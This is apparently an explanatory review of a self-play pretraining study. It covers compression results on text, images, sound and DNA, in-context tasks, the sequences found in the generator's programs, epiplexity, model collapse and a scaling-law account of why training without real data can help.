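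The results are less one-sided for images and sound. The last row of the table below uses figures from *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026). The compressor and Llama 2 figures in the other rows are from Delétang and colleagues, for pieces of 2,048 bytes. PNG and FLAC are standard lossless formats for images and sound, respectively. All values are in bits per byte.

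| Data | Self-play learner, one million weights | Compressors | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 5.34 | gzip 3.85 | 0.71 |
| Images | 5.96 | gzip 5.49, PNG 4.94 | 4.27 |
| Sound, 8-bit | 2.27 | gzip 3.08, FLAC 2.42 | 1.85 |
| Sound, 16-bit | 5.02 | FLAC 4.60 | 4.88 |

The columns use different test files, so gaps of a few tenths of a bit between them mean little. For instance, small colour photographs are probably harder to compress than patches cut from larger grey ones, because their neighbouring pixels are less alike.

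On 8-bit sound, the small learner is ahead of gzip and slightly ahead of FLAC, which was designed for audio. This is its best result in absolute terms, but it may owe a good deal to the recordings. Speech so quiet that its original amplitude stays between −512 and 511 produces only four different byte values, and a predictor that gave each the same chance would score 2 bits per byte without having learned anything about sound waves. Long and colleagues also found large differences between recordings. Their transformers with 90 million weights, trained on 8-bit recordings, got 3.85 bits per byte on spoken digits but only 1.0 on Beethoven piano sonatas. On the digits, FLAC produced files larger than the originals.

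The researchers also don't make clear which recordings their two audio scores refer to, because they describe only 8-bit versions of the speech data. The scores may come from Yoran and colleagues' collection, the source of the DNA, which contains audiobook speech in both 8-bit and 16-bit form. In that case the comparison with gzip and FLAC would be fairly direct, since Delétang and colleagues used the same audiobook recordings.

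The learner's 16-bit score, 5.02 bits per byte, is less encouraging. A 16-bit sample takes two bytes. The high byte carries the broad shape of the wave, much like the single byte of an 8-bit recording, and the low byte carries the fine detail, which looks close to random. If the high byte needs 2.27 bits, as in the 8-bit test, and the low byte needs the full 8, the average is 5.1, close to the actual score. If both scores refer to the same recordings, the learner therefore found almost no patterns in the low bytes. Those bytes do contain patterns, since a transformer that Long and colleagues trained on 16-bit audiobook speech reached 3.8.

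Melodies need their own baseline. In a tune made entirely of quarter notes, three bytes in four are the "hold" symbol. If the tune uses ten pitches equally often, a predictor using only these frequencies scores about 1.6 bits. For a tune in eighth notes, where one byte in two is "hold", it scores about 2.7. The learner's 2.20 lies between the two, so counting symbols would do roughly as well. With random programs the learner reached only 7.09, so melodies are one of the clearest cases of self-play adding something, even if what it adds is simple.

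The self-play learner stands out among small models for the range of data it can handle. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers with between 200,000 and 3.2 million weights on Wikipedia alone. They were very good on text, at 1.4 to 2.5 bits per byte. On images they scored between 15 and 17 bits, and on speech between 10 and 18, far worse than blind guessing, because they gave high probabilities to letters and almost none to anything else. The self-play learner is of similar size, and its worst result on any of the test data is 8.02 bits, on random bytes. It starts each file with few fixed expectations and adapts to what it reads. This advantage holds only over small text models. Llama 2 also trained mainly on text, but it beats the small self-play learner on all four kinds of data in the table.

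### DNA as the hard case

DNA has the highest exponent in the study, at least seven times the published values. The small learner's error on DNA is 2.29 bits per byte, compared with 8 bits for blind guessing, but most of that difference is unrelated to biology.

The eight-symbol alphabet alone accounts for the drop from 8 bits to 3, which is about where the learner trained on random programs stopped, at 3.02. The next gain comes from upper and lower case. The marked stretches are usually long, so the next base nearly always has the same case as the last one. Consider a predictor that gives a 99% chance to the case staying the same and treats the four bases as equally likely. It pays about 2.01 bits when the case stays the same and 8.64 when it changes. If that happens once in every 100 bases, the average is

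$$0.99\times 2.01+0.01\times 8.64\approx 2.08 .$$

That predictor has the alphabet from the start, whereas the learner has to discover it again in each window. The counting predictor described above gives a rough estimate of how much this adds to the score. On 255 bases in a single case, with all four equally common, it scores about 2.17 bits, 0.17 more than a predictor given the four symbols in advance. Two bits for the choice among four bases, 0.08 for the changes of case and 0.17 for finding the alphabet add up to 2.25. The learner scored 2.29, which it could have reached without finding any pattern in the order of the bases.

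Such patterns exist, but they are faint, and ordinary compressors miss them in short sequences. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) tested several codes on DNA that codes for proteins. Lempel–Ziv coding, the family that includes gzip, made the sequence 24% longer, or about 2.5 bits per base if the original takes 2. But comparing codes that read the bases in groups of different lengths showed that this DNA is organised in threes, which is how cells read it. A score clearly below 2 bits per base would be a sign that a self-play learner had found some regularity in the bases themselves, though it might only be that some bases are more common than others or that a stretch repeats.

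The high exponent fits this account. A learner can find the small alphabet and notice that letter case persists fairly early in training, and after that its score can't fall much further. If the floor were 2.1 bits, the small learner would have only 0.19 bits of reducible error. Ten times the computing power would remove 63% of that error, a larger share than for any other data in the study, but would lower the score by only 0.12 bits.

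## Checking what the two models have learned

A score in bits per byte doesn't show which rules the learner has picked up. On web text, for example, it combines the effects of spelling, spacing, repeated words and much else. The researchers therefore also gave the learner six small tasks with known rules. They searched the generator's programs for sequences a mathematician would recognise.

### Six tasks to work out from examples

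All six tasks use the same layout. Each example starts with a 0, followed by the input bytes and the answer. After several complete examples, the learner reads another 0 and a new input and has to supply the answer. Its weights stay fixed, so it can infer the task only from the earlier examples.

| Task | What the learner reads last | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 0 5 9 2 | 2 9 5 |
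| Stack | 0 250 1 250 2 251 2 250 3 251 | 3 |
| Associative recall | 0 40 (after an earlier 0 40 7) | 7 |
| Sum modulo 256 | 0 200 73 | 17 |
| Maximum | 0 31 190 77 | 190 |
| Minimum | 0 31 190 77 | 31 |

To reverse a string, the learner has to copy each successive byte from farther back. The first byte of the answer repeats the byte just before it, the second repeats the byte three places back, and the third repeats the byte five places back.

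A stack is a pile in which only the top item can be reached. Byte 250 puts the next byte on the stack, and byte 251 takes the top one off. In the table, 1 and 2 go on, 2 comes off, 3 goes on, and the last 251 takes off the 3. Repeating the byte that went on most recently would give the right answer here, and does so at least half the time. But after 250 1 250 2 251 2 251 the answer is 1, and finding it requires keeping track of what is still on the stack.

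Associative recall begins with a list of all the pairs in a small dictionary. At that stage, nobody could guess the second byte of a pair from the first. Pairs from the list then reappear at random, and the learner can predict the second byte by finding where the first byte appeared earlier and copying the byte that followed it.

### Results on the six tasks

After enough examples, the self-play learner is right almost 100% of the time on reversal, the stack and recall. It also improves steadily on the other three tasks as the number of examples grows. The researchers count an answer as right if the learner gives the correct byte the highest probability. This measure is generous, because a correct byte with a probability of 30% counts as a full success if no other byte is more likely.

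On maximum and minimum, the learner is right 6 to 8% of the time before it has seen any examples, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to repeat earlier bytes, which helps because the answer to both tasks is always one of the inputs. The tendency must be fairly weak, since always repeating one of the inputs would score 50% with two inputs and 33% with three. A learner can also score well on these tasks by using shortcuts. With two inputs, for example, it would find the maximum three times in four, without comparing the numbers, if it repeated the second when that was 128 or more and the first otherwise.

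Learners trained on random programs show little sign of working out any of the tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues also found only a small gain with their own random programs. But Bloem found in-context learning with random LSTMs, which don't adapt to the learner either, so the poor result may not hold for every source without a trained generator.

Learners trained on random grammars do well on recall but have only slight success on the rest. Their success on recall makes sense because each training sequence comes from one small grammar and repeats the same combinations of bytes, so predicting what followed a byte last time is also a good strategy in training.

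Their weakness at reversal is more surprising, since context-free grammars can produce mirror images. Random grammars hardly ever do, which may explain the weakness. A mirror-image grammar needs a separate rule for every byte, with that byte on both sides of a placeholder. By a rough count, only one random rule in 200 has this form.

A near-perfect score at one length doesn't show that a network has learned a general method. The reversal and stack tasks come from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), in which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The strings used only two letters, so guessing would score 50%. The best transformers scored 62% on reversal and 58% on the stack task, while networks with a built-in stack scored 100% on both. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed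 because the longer strings contained positions that never occurred in training.

In the self-play tests, all the words in a reversal sequence have the same length, so the learner could pass by learning one fixed copying distance for each position in the answer. A harder test would show it four-byte words and then ask it to reverse an eight-byte word. That test would need a marker between the input and the answer, because otherwise the learner couldn't tell where the longer word ends.

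### The sum task, one example at a time

The researchers followed the learner's predictions on the sum task as the number of examples grew. With no examples, it mostly predicts bytes that are common in general. After a few examples, it begins to copy earlier bytes and gives them high probabilities, which are usually wrong. After several such mistakes, it spreads its probabilities over a very wide range. Entropy, a measure of this spread, rises at that point:

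$$H=-\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

It is 8 bits when all 256 bytes are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain.

The learner then works out addition in two halves. A byte consists of eight binary digits, or bits, and its value is 16 times the number in the high four plus the number in the low four. In the example from the table, 200 is 12 × 16 + 8 and 73 is 4 × 16 + 9. The low halves add up to 17, which gives 1 with a carry of 1. The high halves and the carry also add up to 17, which wraps round at 16 to give 1. The answer is 1 × 16 + 1 = 17.

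After about four examples, the learner gets the low half right, and after about eight it also gets the high half right. Further examples mainly reduce its uncertainty. If it were certain of the low half but gave every high half equal probability, 16 candidates would remain and its entropy would be 4 bits. The low half is easier because it depends only on the low halves of the inputs. The high half also depends on the carry, which occurs in about 47% of cases, so adding the high halves without it would give the right answer only slightly more than half the time.

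Eight examples take up 32 bytes, and there are 65,025 possible pairs of inputs. The learner can't have built an addition table from so little. It must have acquired something close to addition during self-play, and the examples let it pick out that rule from the others it has learned.

An ideal predictor could do this faster. Suppose it gives addition a prior probability of one in a million and otherwise expects random bytes. Each correct sum multiplies the odds in favour of addition by 256, so after three examples the odds are about 17 to 1.

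The learner may have practised this rule. In the sum task, the answer is the sum of the two bytes before it, wrapping round at 256. A Fibonacci sequence continues the same way. The machine can also print the test itself. In the program `+[>.>,.>,.<R>.]`, the shortcut `R` adds the current cell's value to the cell on the right and empties the current cell. Each pass of the loop prints a 0, two random bytes and their sum.

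This program is 15 symbols long and would come up about once in 15 quintillion random draws. But a trained generator could make it far more likely, and the researchers did not search for programs of this kind. The self-play learner certainly never trained on photographs, but it is less certain whether it trained on something like the sum task.

### Recognisable sequences in the generator's programs

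The researchers looked for five families of sequences in the programs from their self-play runs, with all arithmetic wrapping round at 256. In an arithmetic sequence, the difference between neighbours stays the same. In a quadratic sequence, the differences change by a constant amount. For example, one program printed 9, 25, 59, 111, where the differences are 16, 34 and 52, each 18 more than the last. A cubic sequence takes one more round of subtraction to reach a constant. The other two families are geometric sequences with any multiplier and Fibonacci-like sequences with any starting pair.

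A program could print up to 30 unrelated bytes first, but everything after them had to follow the rule. The researchers also excluded sequences that repeat within fewer than 30 bytes, because otherwise many trivial outputs would count. Doubling, for instance, gives 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, then zeros for ever, because 256 wraps round to 0.

For comparison, they ran the same search on their 164 million random programs.

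| Family | Earliest round in self-play | Found in 164 million random programs | Expected first round with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1,526 | about 105 |
| Geometric | 256 | 0 | more than 53,000 |
| Fibonacci | 512 | 0 | more than 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 512 | 0 | more than 53,000 |
| Cubic | 512 | 0 | more than 53,000 |

The researchers saved the self-play programs only every 256 rounds, so a family listed at round 512 may have first appeared at any time after round 256. They checked the random programs at every round, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to self-play.

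The arithmetic sequence in round 0 is not evidence of learning, because the generator had not yet been updated. A round of 1,024 random programs contains an arithmetic sequence about 1% of the time. The researchers searched several runs, so the sequence may have appeared in one of them by chance.

The figure of 53,000 comes from a standard argument about events that never happen in a sample. If a program from some family has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

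$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{1.64\times10^{8}}\approx1.8\times10^{-8}.$$

At that probability, the first success takes about 55 million draws on average, or a little over 53,000 rounds of 1,024 programs each. If $p$ is smaller, it takes more draws.

All four families have the same bound only because each had zero hits, and their real frequencies are probably very different. The Fibonacci program `,[.C>.C>]` has nine symbols, so a random program begins with it once in $19^9$ (323 billion) draws. At 1,024 draws a round, that is about 315 million rounds, although counting other programs with similar output would reduce that number.

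The count of zero for geometric sequences is hard to explain. The study's own example, `+[.L>]`, is as short as `+[.++]` and also loops for ever, so a random program begins with it just as often, once in 47 million draws. The sample should include three or four such programs. Replacing the first `+` with `-` also works, and replacing it with `,` works for three out of four random byte values. With these variants, the expected number is nearly ten, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 10,000. Perhaps a tight limit on running time cut these programs short in the random sample, or the search missed them.

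This hardly weakens the case for the generator. Even at the higher rate, random drawing would produce a geometric sequence only about once every 17,000 rounds, and self-play produced one by round 256.

By round 512, the generator's probabilities must have changed a great deal. One particular nine-symbol program can be expected once among a round's 1,024 new programs only if its symbols have an average probability of about 46%, compared with about 5% under uniform drawing.

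### Whether these sequences help the learner

Press coverage also mentioned the Fibonacci sequence. Wullman called it a universal pattern and presented its appearance as a sign that the system had learned to produce clearly structured sequences that could help the second model. The researchers similarly say in their results that discovering such sequences is one mechanism by which self-play improves faster than random programs. Later in the paper, however, they leave it to future work to determine whether the sequences contribute to the transfer at all.

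The later statement fits the evidence better. The table shows when each family first appeared but not how common it became, and a single Fibonacci program among thousands would teach the learner very little. For example, random programs occasionally print an arithmetic sequence, but the small learner trained on them predicted such sequences hardly better than guessing. Later generators write better training data overall, but that could be due to other programs that nobody has classified.

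The researchers name two kinds of test that could settle the matter. The first is circuit analysis, which traces the parts of a network that produce a particular prediction. It could show whether the learner uses the same parts to continue a Fibonacci sequence, solve the sum task and predict a recording.

The second is a curriculum ablation, in which researchers remove one kind of exercise and train a new learner without it. They could replace every Fibonacci-like program in the pool with another of similar length and repeat the tests. If the new learner did worse than the original on the sum task but just as well on text, images and sound, the Fibonacci programs would have taught the original learner to add without contributing much to the transfer.

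## Explaining how training without real data can work

The learner got better at predicting real data without training on any. According to a long-standing argument from information theory, that should be impossible.

### The objection from information theory

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Processing cannot add information. Whatever a computer does to its input, the output holds nothing that was not already in the input or the program.
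2. Self-play begins with a short program, the training code, and a supply of random numbers.
3. So the trained learner holds nothing beyond that code and those random numbers, and neither helps anyone predict a photograph.

The first premise is a theorem, and it comes in two versions. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the data processing inequality says that no processing of some data can increase what the data reveal about anything else. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a string $x$ by $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any computable transformation $f$,

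$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant.

By this measure, oddly, the largest self-play model learned almost nothing from 34 billion bytes of training. Its weights take up about 98 megabytes, at four bytes each. But anyone with the training code and the random seeds could repeat the run and get the same weights, provided the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly. The shortest program that prints the weights is therefore no longer than the code and the seeds, which would fit in a small file.

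Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the same reasoning applies to AlphaZero. It started from the rules of chess and a simple learning algorithm, and ended up with megabytes of weights that encode openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces. They conclude that the usual measures of information miss what such a program has learned, because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. That observer could work out the best move from the rules without a book of openings, but a real player can't, and so learns something new and useful from the book.

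Bloem similarly argues that a computer can add structure to noise. Finzi and colleagues provide a way to measure how much structure there is.

### Measuring structure separately from noise

Their measure starts from the best description of the data that a limited observer could use. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of all programs that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best of them is the one that makes the total description shortest:

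$$P^\star=\underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\;\Bigl\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to store the data using the program, as in compression. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the winning program, $|P^\star|$, the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term, evaluated for the winning program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to that observer.

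A file of zeros has low entropy and low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A file of random bytes has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that gives every byte the same probability. Data has high epiplexity only if a long, detailed program predicts it better than a short one can.

Finzi and colleagues show the difference with elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. In the table, "XOR" gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and "OR" gives 1 if at least one is.

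| Rule | New value of a cell | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of the left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left XOR (cell OR right) | Highest | None |
| 54 | Cell XOR (left OR right) | Medium | High |

Rule 15 moves the row one place to the right and swaps 0s and 1s. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so the answer is the starting row shifted 48 places. The model found this quickly and had nothing more to learn. On rule 30 its error never fell. On rule 54 it kept improving throughout training, because that rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways.

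Rules 30 and 54 have the same formula with the cell and its left neighbour swapped. Their shortest programs are almost the same length, and an observer with unlimited time would find both equally easy because it would simply apply the rule 48 times. Only an observer with limited time benefits from knowing how the moving patterns behave. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained a second model that could work through the steps one at a time. Above a certain amount of computing power, this brute-force method gave the shorter description, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

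So the first premise of the objection fails for limited observers. Finzi and colleagues prove part of this. A good random number generator can stretch a short seed into a long string, which by Shannon's measure contains no more information than the seed. But the string looks almost completely random to any observer with a realistic time limit, so a fixed procedure has increased the time-bounded entropy. The increase is in noise, and their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The evidence that simple programs can produce large amounts of structure comes from experiments such as the one with rule 54.

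A limited learner can also gain abilities that the program generating its data lacks. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of how likely each symbol is to follow each other one, then hid part of the table from the model. The generating program only looks up probabilities, but to predict well, the model also had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, and it learned to do so. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

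The self-play learner is in a similar position. The program `,[.C>.C>]` adds numbers and prints them. It doesn't work out a rule from examples. But the learner never sees the program, so it has to judge from the first few bytes which of many possible programs is running. This is probably how a model can develop in-context learning from the output of programs that don't do it themselves.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

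Nobody can search through all the programs in $\mathcal{P}_T$, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead and estimate the length of $P^\star$ from the course of training. Let $Z_i$ be the $i$-th piece of training data, $P_i$ the network just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ the network at the end. The estimate is

$$|P^\star|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Bigl(\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Bigr),$$

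which is roughly the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. Here is an invented example with four million bytes of each kind of data. The middle columns give the average error in bits per byte.

| Data | First million | Second | Third | Fourth | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 million bits |
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Structured data | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 5.5 million bits |

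The final error on the structured data is 3.5, so the four blocks contribute 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 million bits. The estimate is higher when the error falls further and keeps falling for longer, regardless of how low it ends up.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is not rigorous, and they also give a sounder method that takes 2 to 10 times as long to run. The shortcut's estimates were typically several times larger than the sounder method's, but the two mostly agreed on which data had more structure.

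Finzi and colleagues also tested whether epiplexity predicts success on other kinds of data. In one test, they trained models on chess games in one of two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which a model can work out by following the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game might have reached it. This harder format had the higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had started with it did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural data, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least, with over 99% of their information random. That fits the common observation that training on text carries over to more tasks than training on images. Finzi and colleagues warn, however, that epiplexity measures only the amount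 of structure, so a model may learn a great deal that is useless for a particular task.

### Whether the generator's programs gain structure

Cowsik and colleagues used the quick estimate to test whether the generator's output improves during self-play. For each of several endpoints in a run, they took 16 evenly spaced snapshots of the generator up to that point and collected 4.19 million programs, an equal number from each snapshot. For the starting point, they used only the untrained generator. They then trained a new learner with one million weights on each collection, and repeated this with four random starts. Each learner made one pass through its collection, so all got the same amount of training.

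As the endpoint moved later, the collection's epiplexity rose and the new learners' error on real text, sound and images fell. These learners had played no part in the original run, so the later programs must be better training material in general, not just suited to one learner. They also trained on a fixed collection, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on giving a learner the right exercise at the right moment.

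The experiment doesn't show that higher epiplexity caused the better predictions. Both epiplexity and prediction quality rise during a run, so anything else that changes steadily, such as average program length, would also correlate with better predictions. The untrained generator is also an easy baseline, since many of its programs print only zeros or stop after a few bytes. A useful comparison would repeat the test on a generator trained with shuffled rewards. If epiplexity then rose less, and the predictions were worse by a similar amount, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

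Each collection also combines everything the generator wrote up to that point, so good programs from earlier snapshots would partly hide a temporary drop in quality between two endpoints. This matters because researchers who measured single rounds in another self-play system found much less steady results.

### Why other self-play systems stall

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that most self-play with language models soon stops producing anything new to learn. Their position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They point to several systems that peaked early and then declined. In Absolute Zero, for example, the model that sets the tasks tended to drift towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

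Researchers reran self-play in the style of Absolute Zero and estimated epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure in data, with an adapted version of Finzi and colleagues' method. It fluctuated sharply between iterations and didn't rise steadily on any of the three kinds of task. In a separate comparison, tasks that involved writing a program to fit given inputs and outputs contained far more learnable structure than tasks that involved finding a missing input or output. The self-play learner's task is closest to the program-writing kind because it sees only a program's output, although it never has to write out the program.

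Liu and colleagues say that a self-play system needs three things to keep improving, and self-play pretraining has them to different degrees.

The first is that solving a task stays harder than setting it. This gap is built into self-play pretraining. The generator needs only nine symbols to write the Fibonacci program, and the machine computes the answers, while the learner has to infer the rule from the output. But the gap is useful only if the learner can close it. The learner gains nothing from a program whose output looks like that of rule 30, though such a program is just as easy to write.

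Models also need to be able to grow, because a model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure. Cowsik and colleagues' learners lack this ability, since none of them gets bigger during a run. The smooth scaling curves come from combining separate runs of different sizes. But a larger model isn't always better. When Liu and colleagues measured the same tasks with larger and larger models, the learnable structure first rose and then fell, which they attributed to the largest models memorising the data. The snapshot experiment used only learners with one million weights, so a larger learner might rank the collections differently.

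The third requirement is a supply of information from outside. In the systems that Liu and colleagues discuss, a closed loop can only rearrange what the language model already knew. Self-play pretraining starts with no prior knowledge, and the results of running programs are new to both models. The number of possible programs is practically unlimited, so the loop is unlikely to run out of patterns, but the generator may stop finding new ones. The loop also never receives any facts about the world.

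Liu and colleagues note that epiplexity is a recent measure that few researchers have tested. The same caution applies to the snapshot experiment.

### How self-play differs from model collapse

Model collapse might seem to be the obvious fate of a system that trains only on its own output. In the standard account by Gal and colleagues, it happens because each generation of a model learns from a finite sample of what the last one wrote. Suppose a rare word makes up one in 1,000 words, and the next model trains on 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is

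$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 37\%.$$

If an outcome is missing from the sample, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation of models can bring it back. Errors also arise when a model can't represent the data exactly or when the training method doesn't find the best fit.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which models collapse. Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, noted that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data at each generation. When they added new data to the original data instead of replacing it, their models did not collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting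 all earlier data, but consider the loss of rare content a real danger.

The newest results concern how much real data is enough. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the simplest case, in which the "model" is a bell curve that researchers refit again and again to a growing pool of real and generated points. If every batch is the same size and a share $s_t$ of batch $t$ is real, the estimates approach the truth exactly when

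$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{s_t}{t}=\infty .$$

A constant share of 1% satisfies this condition because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, but a share that shrinks as $1/t$ fails it because the sum of $1/t^2$ stays below 1.65. A guarantee that holds only in the limit can be of little practical help. Once more than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly than it would with real data, and a higher generated share slows it further. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The two papers may not contradict each other, since a small share can be enough in the long run but far too little for any training run that people can afford.

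None of these thresholds applies to the self-play learner. It has no real data to preserve, and it trains on the machine's output rather than on its own predictions.

The generator is more exposed because it learns by imitating its own earlier programs in finite batches, so a rare kind of program can disappear from its output, just as a rare word can. Two parts of the method work against this. Replaying programs from a bank keeps old ones in the training data, much as Gromov and colleagues kept their original data. The penalty for moving away from the universal prior pulls the generator back towards a fixed formula. Resampling can't change that formula, so the formula partly serves the purpose that fresh real data serve in Turgeman and Tirer's model.

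Self-play would still count as a failure under some definitions of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model doing significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. The self-play learner surely meets that definition on English text, even though it improved throughout its training.

### Splitting the error into two parts

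Epiplexity helps explain how the learner can acquire structure at all. It doesn't explain why the error on natural data falls along such a regular curve. For that, Cowsik and colleagues start from a standard formula for the error of an ordinary language model with $N$ weights that has trained on an amount $D$ of natural data:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

$E$ is the part of the error that nothing can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it sees more data. The researchers then split the third term, on the grounds that natural data teach two things at once:

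$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\frac{B}{D_c^{\beta}}+\frac{C}{D_u^{\gamma}} .$$

$D_c$ is the amount of contingent information available to the model, such as spellings, names and dates. $D_u$ is the amount of universal structure, such as copying and nesting.

During self-play no natural data arrive, so $D_c$ stays the same and its term becomes a constant. Adding that constant to $E$ gives a new and higher floor, $E'$. Only universal structure can still grow. The researchers assume that it grows as a power of the amount of self-play data $T$, so that $D_u\propto T^{\eta}$. Substituting this gives

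$$L=E'+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{C'}{T^{\gamma\eta}} .$$

This has the same form as the formula for ordinary training, but it uses self-play data instead of natural data and has a higher floor. If $\gamma\eta$ is 0.2, for example, ten times as much self-play reduces the last term by about 37%.

To get from here to the measured curves takes one more step, because the study's exponents describe computing power and not the amount of data. The conversion is the one that the researchers used for the published exponents, with $\gamma\eta$ in place of $\beta$:

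$$b=\frac{\alpha\,\gamma\eta}{\alpha+\gamma\eta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma\eta=\frac{\alpha b}{\alpha-b}.$$

The researchers say that their exponents estimate $\gamma\eta$, but they do so only after the conversion. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the exponent of 0.123 measured for web text converts to a $\gamma\eta$ of 0.21.

### Testing the account

The account predicts a power law mainly because it assumes one. The derivation doesn't explain why universal structure should accumulate as a power of $T$ and not, say, level off once the generator has found the common patterns. If epiplexity is a fair measure of universal structure, the researchers could use the snapshot experiment to check whether epiplexity follows a power law from one endpoint to the next. They report only that it grows steadily.

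**The value of $D_c$.** In their discussion, Cowsik and colleagues say that $D_c$ is "held fixed at zero" during training. Taken literally, this makes $B/D_c^{\beta}$ infinite, while the real learner's error is finite. The simplest repair is to count what the learner reads during the test. By the middle of an English web page, it has seen which letters are common and which words keep coming back, and that is contingent information, supplied by the page itself. One could write the term as

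$$\frac{B}{(D_0+D_c)^{\beta}},$$

where $D_0$ stands for what the context supplies, so that the term stays finite when $D_c$ is zero.

Researchers could test the repaired version in two ways. First, the floor should be lower when the learner can read more of a file before making its predictions. Cowsik and colleagues hint at this in a footnote, saying that the higher floor is unavoidable with a limited context but might not be with an infinite one. Second, researchers could replace every letter of an English text with some other byte, using the same replacements throughout. A model trained on English would do very badly on the new text, while a learner with no contingent information about English should do about as well as before, apart from any preference it has for particular byte values.

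The researchers found self-play exponents broadly comparable to those for training on natural data. They cautiously suggest that universal structure may therefore account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. This inference needs a further assumption. Suppose contingent information grows as $D^{\nu}$ and universal structure as $D^{\mu}$ when a model trains on an amount $D$ of natural data. In the long run the slower of the two improvements dominates, so the observed exponent is the smaller of $\beta\nu$ and $\gamma\mu$. The corresponding exponent for self-play is $\gamma\eta$.

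If universal structure is the bottleneck in ordinary training, the two exponents match only when $\eta$ is close to $\mu$, that is, when self-play and natural data supply universal structure at about the same rate. Nobody has measured either rate. The exponents can also match by coincidence. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.4, $\eta$ is 0.5, $\mu$ is 1 and $\beta\nu$ is 0.2, the exponent for self-play is $\gamma\eta$ = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The exponent for natural data is the smaller of $\beta\nu$ = 0.2 and $\gamma\mu$ = 0.4, which is also 0.2. In this case contingent information is the bottleneck in ordinary training, even though the match seems to suggest that universal structure is.

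If the rates $\eta$ and $\mu$ are equal, the exponent for natural data can't be higher than the one for self-play, because it is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is the self-play exponent. With the same $\alpha$ on both sides, this also holds for the exponents for computing power. The study's results for text and sound fit this prediction, but those for formal proofs and C code don't, since training on natural data gives the higher exponent for both. The most likely explanation is that real proofs and programs supply the structure that matters in those domains faster than self-play does. Random grammars also beat self-play on code, which lends some support to this explanation.

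Cowsik and colleagues fitted the floor separately for each kind of data. This is reasonable because English and DNA involve different amounts of contingent information, but it makes the account hard to refute, since any shortfall on a dataset can be attributed to its floor. Under the theory, the floor should be higher after self-play than after training on the kind of data being tested, and the gap would measure the contingent information. If the floors for web text were 3 bits per byte after self-play and 0.5 after ordinary training, knowledge specific to English text would account for 2.5 bits per byte. The study's table of exponents does not include the floors, so readers can't make this comparison.

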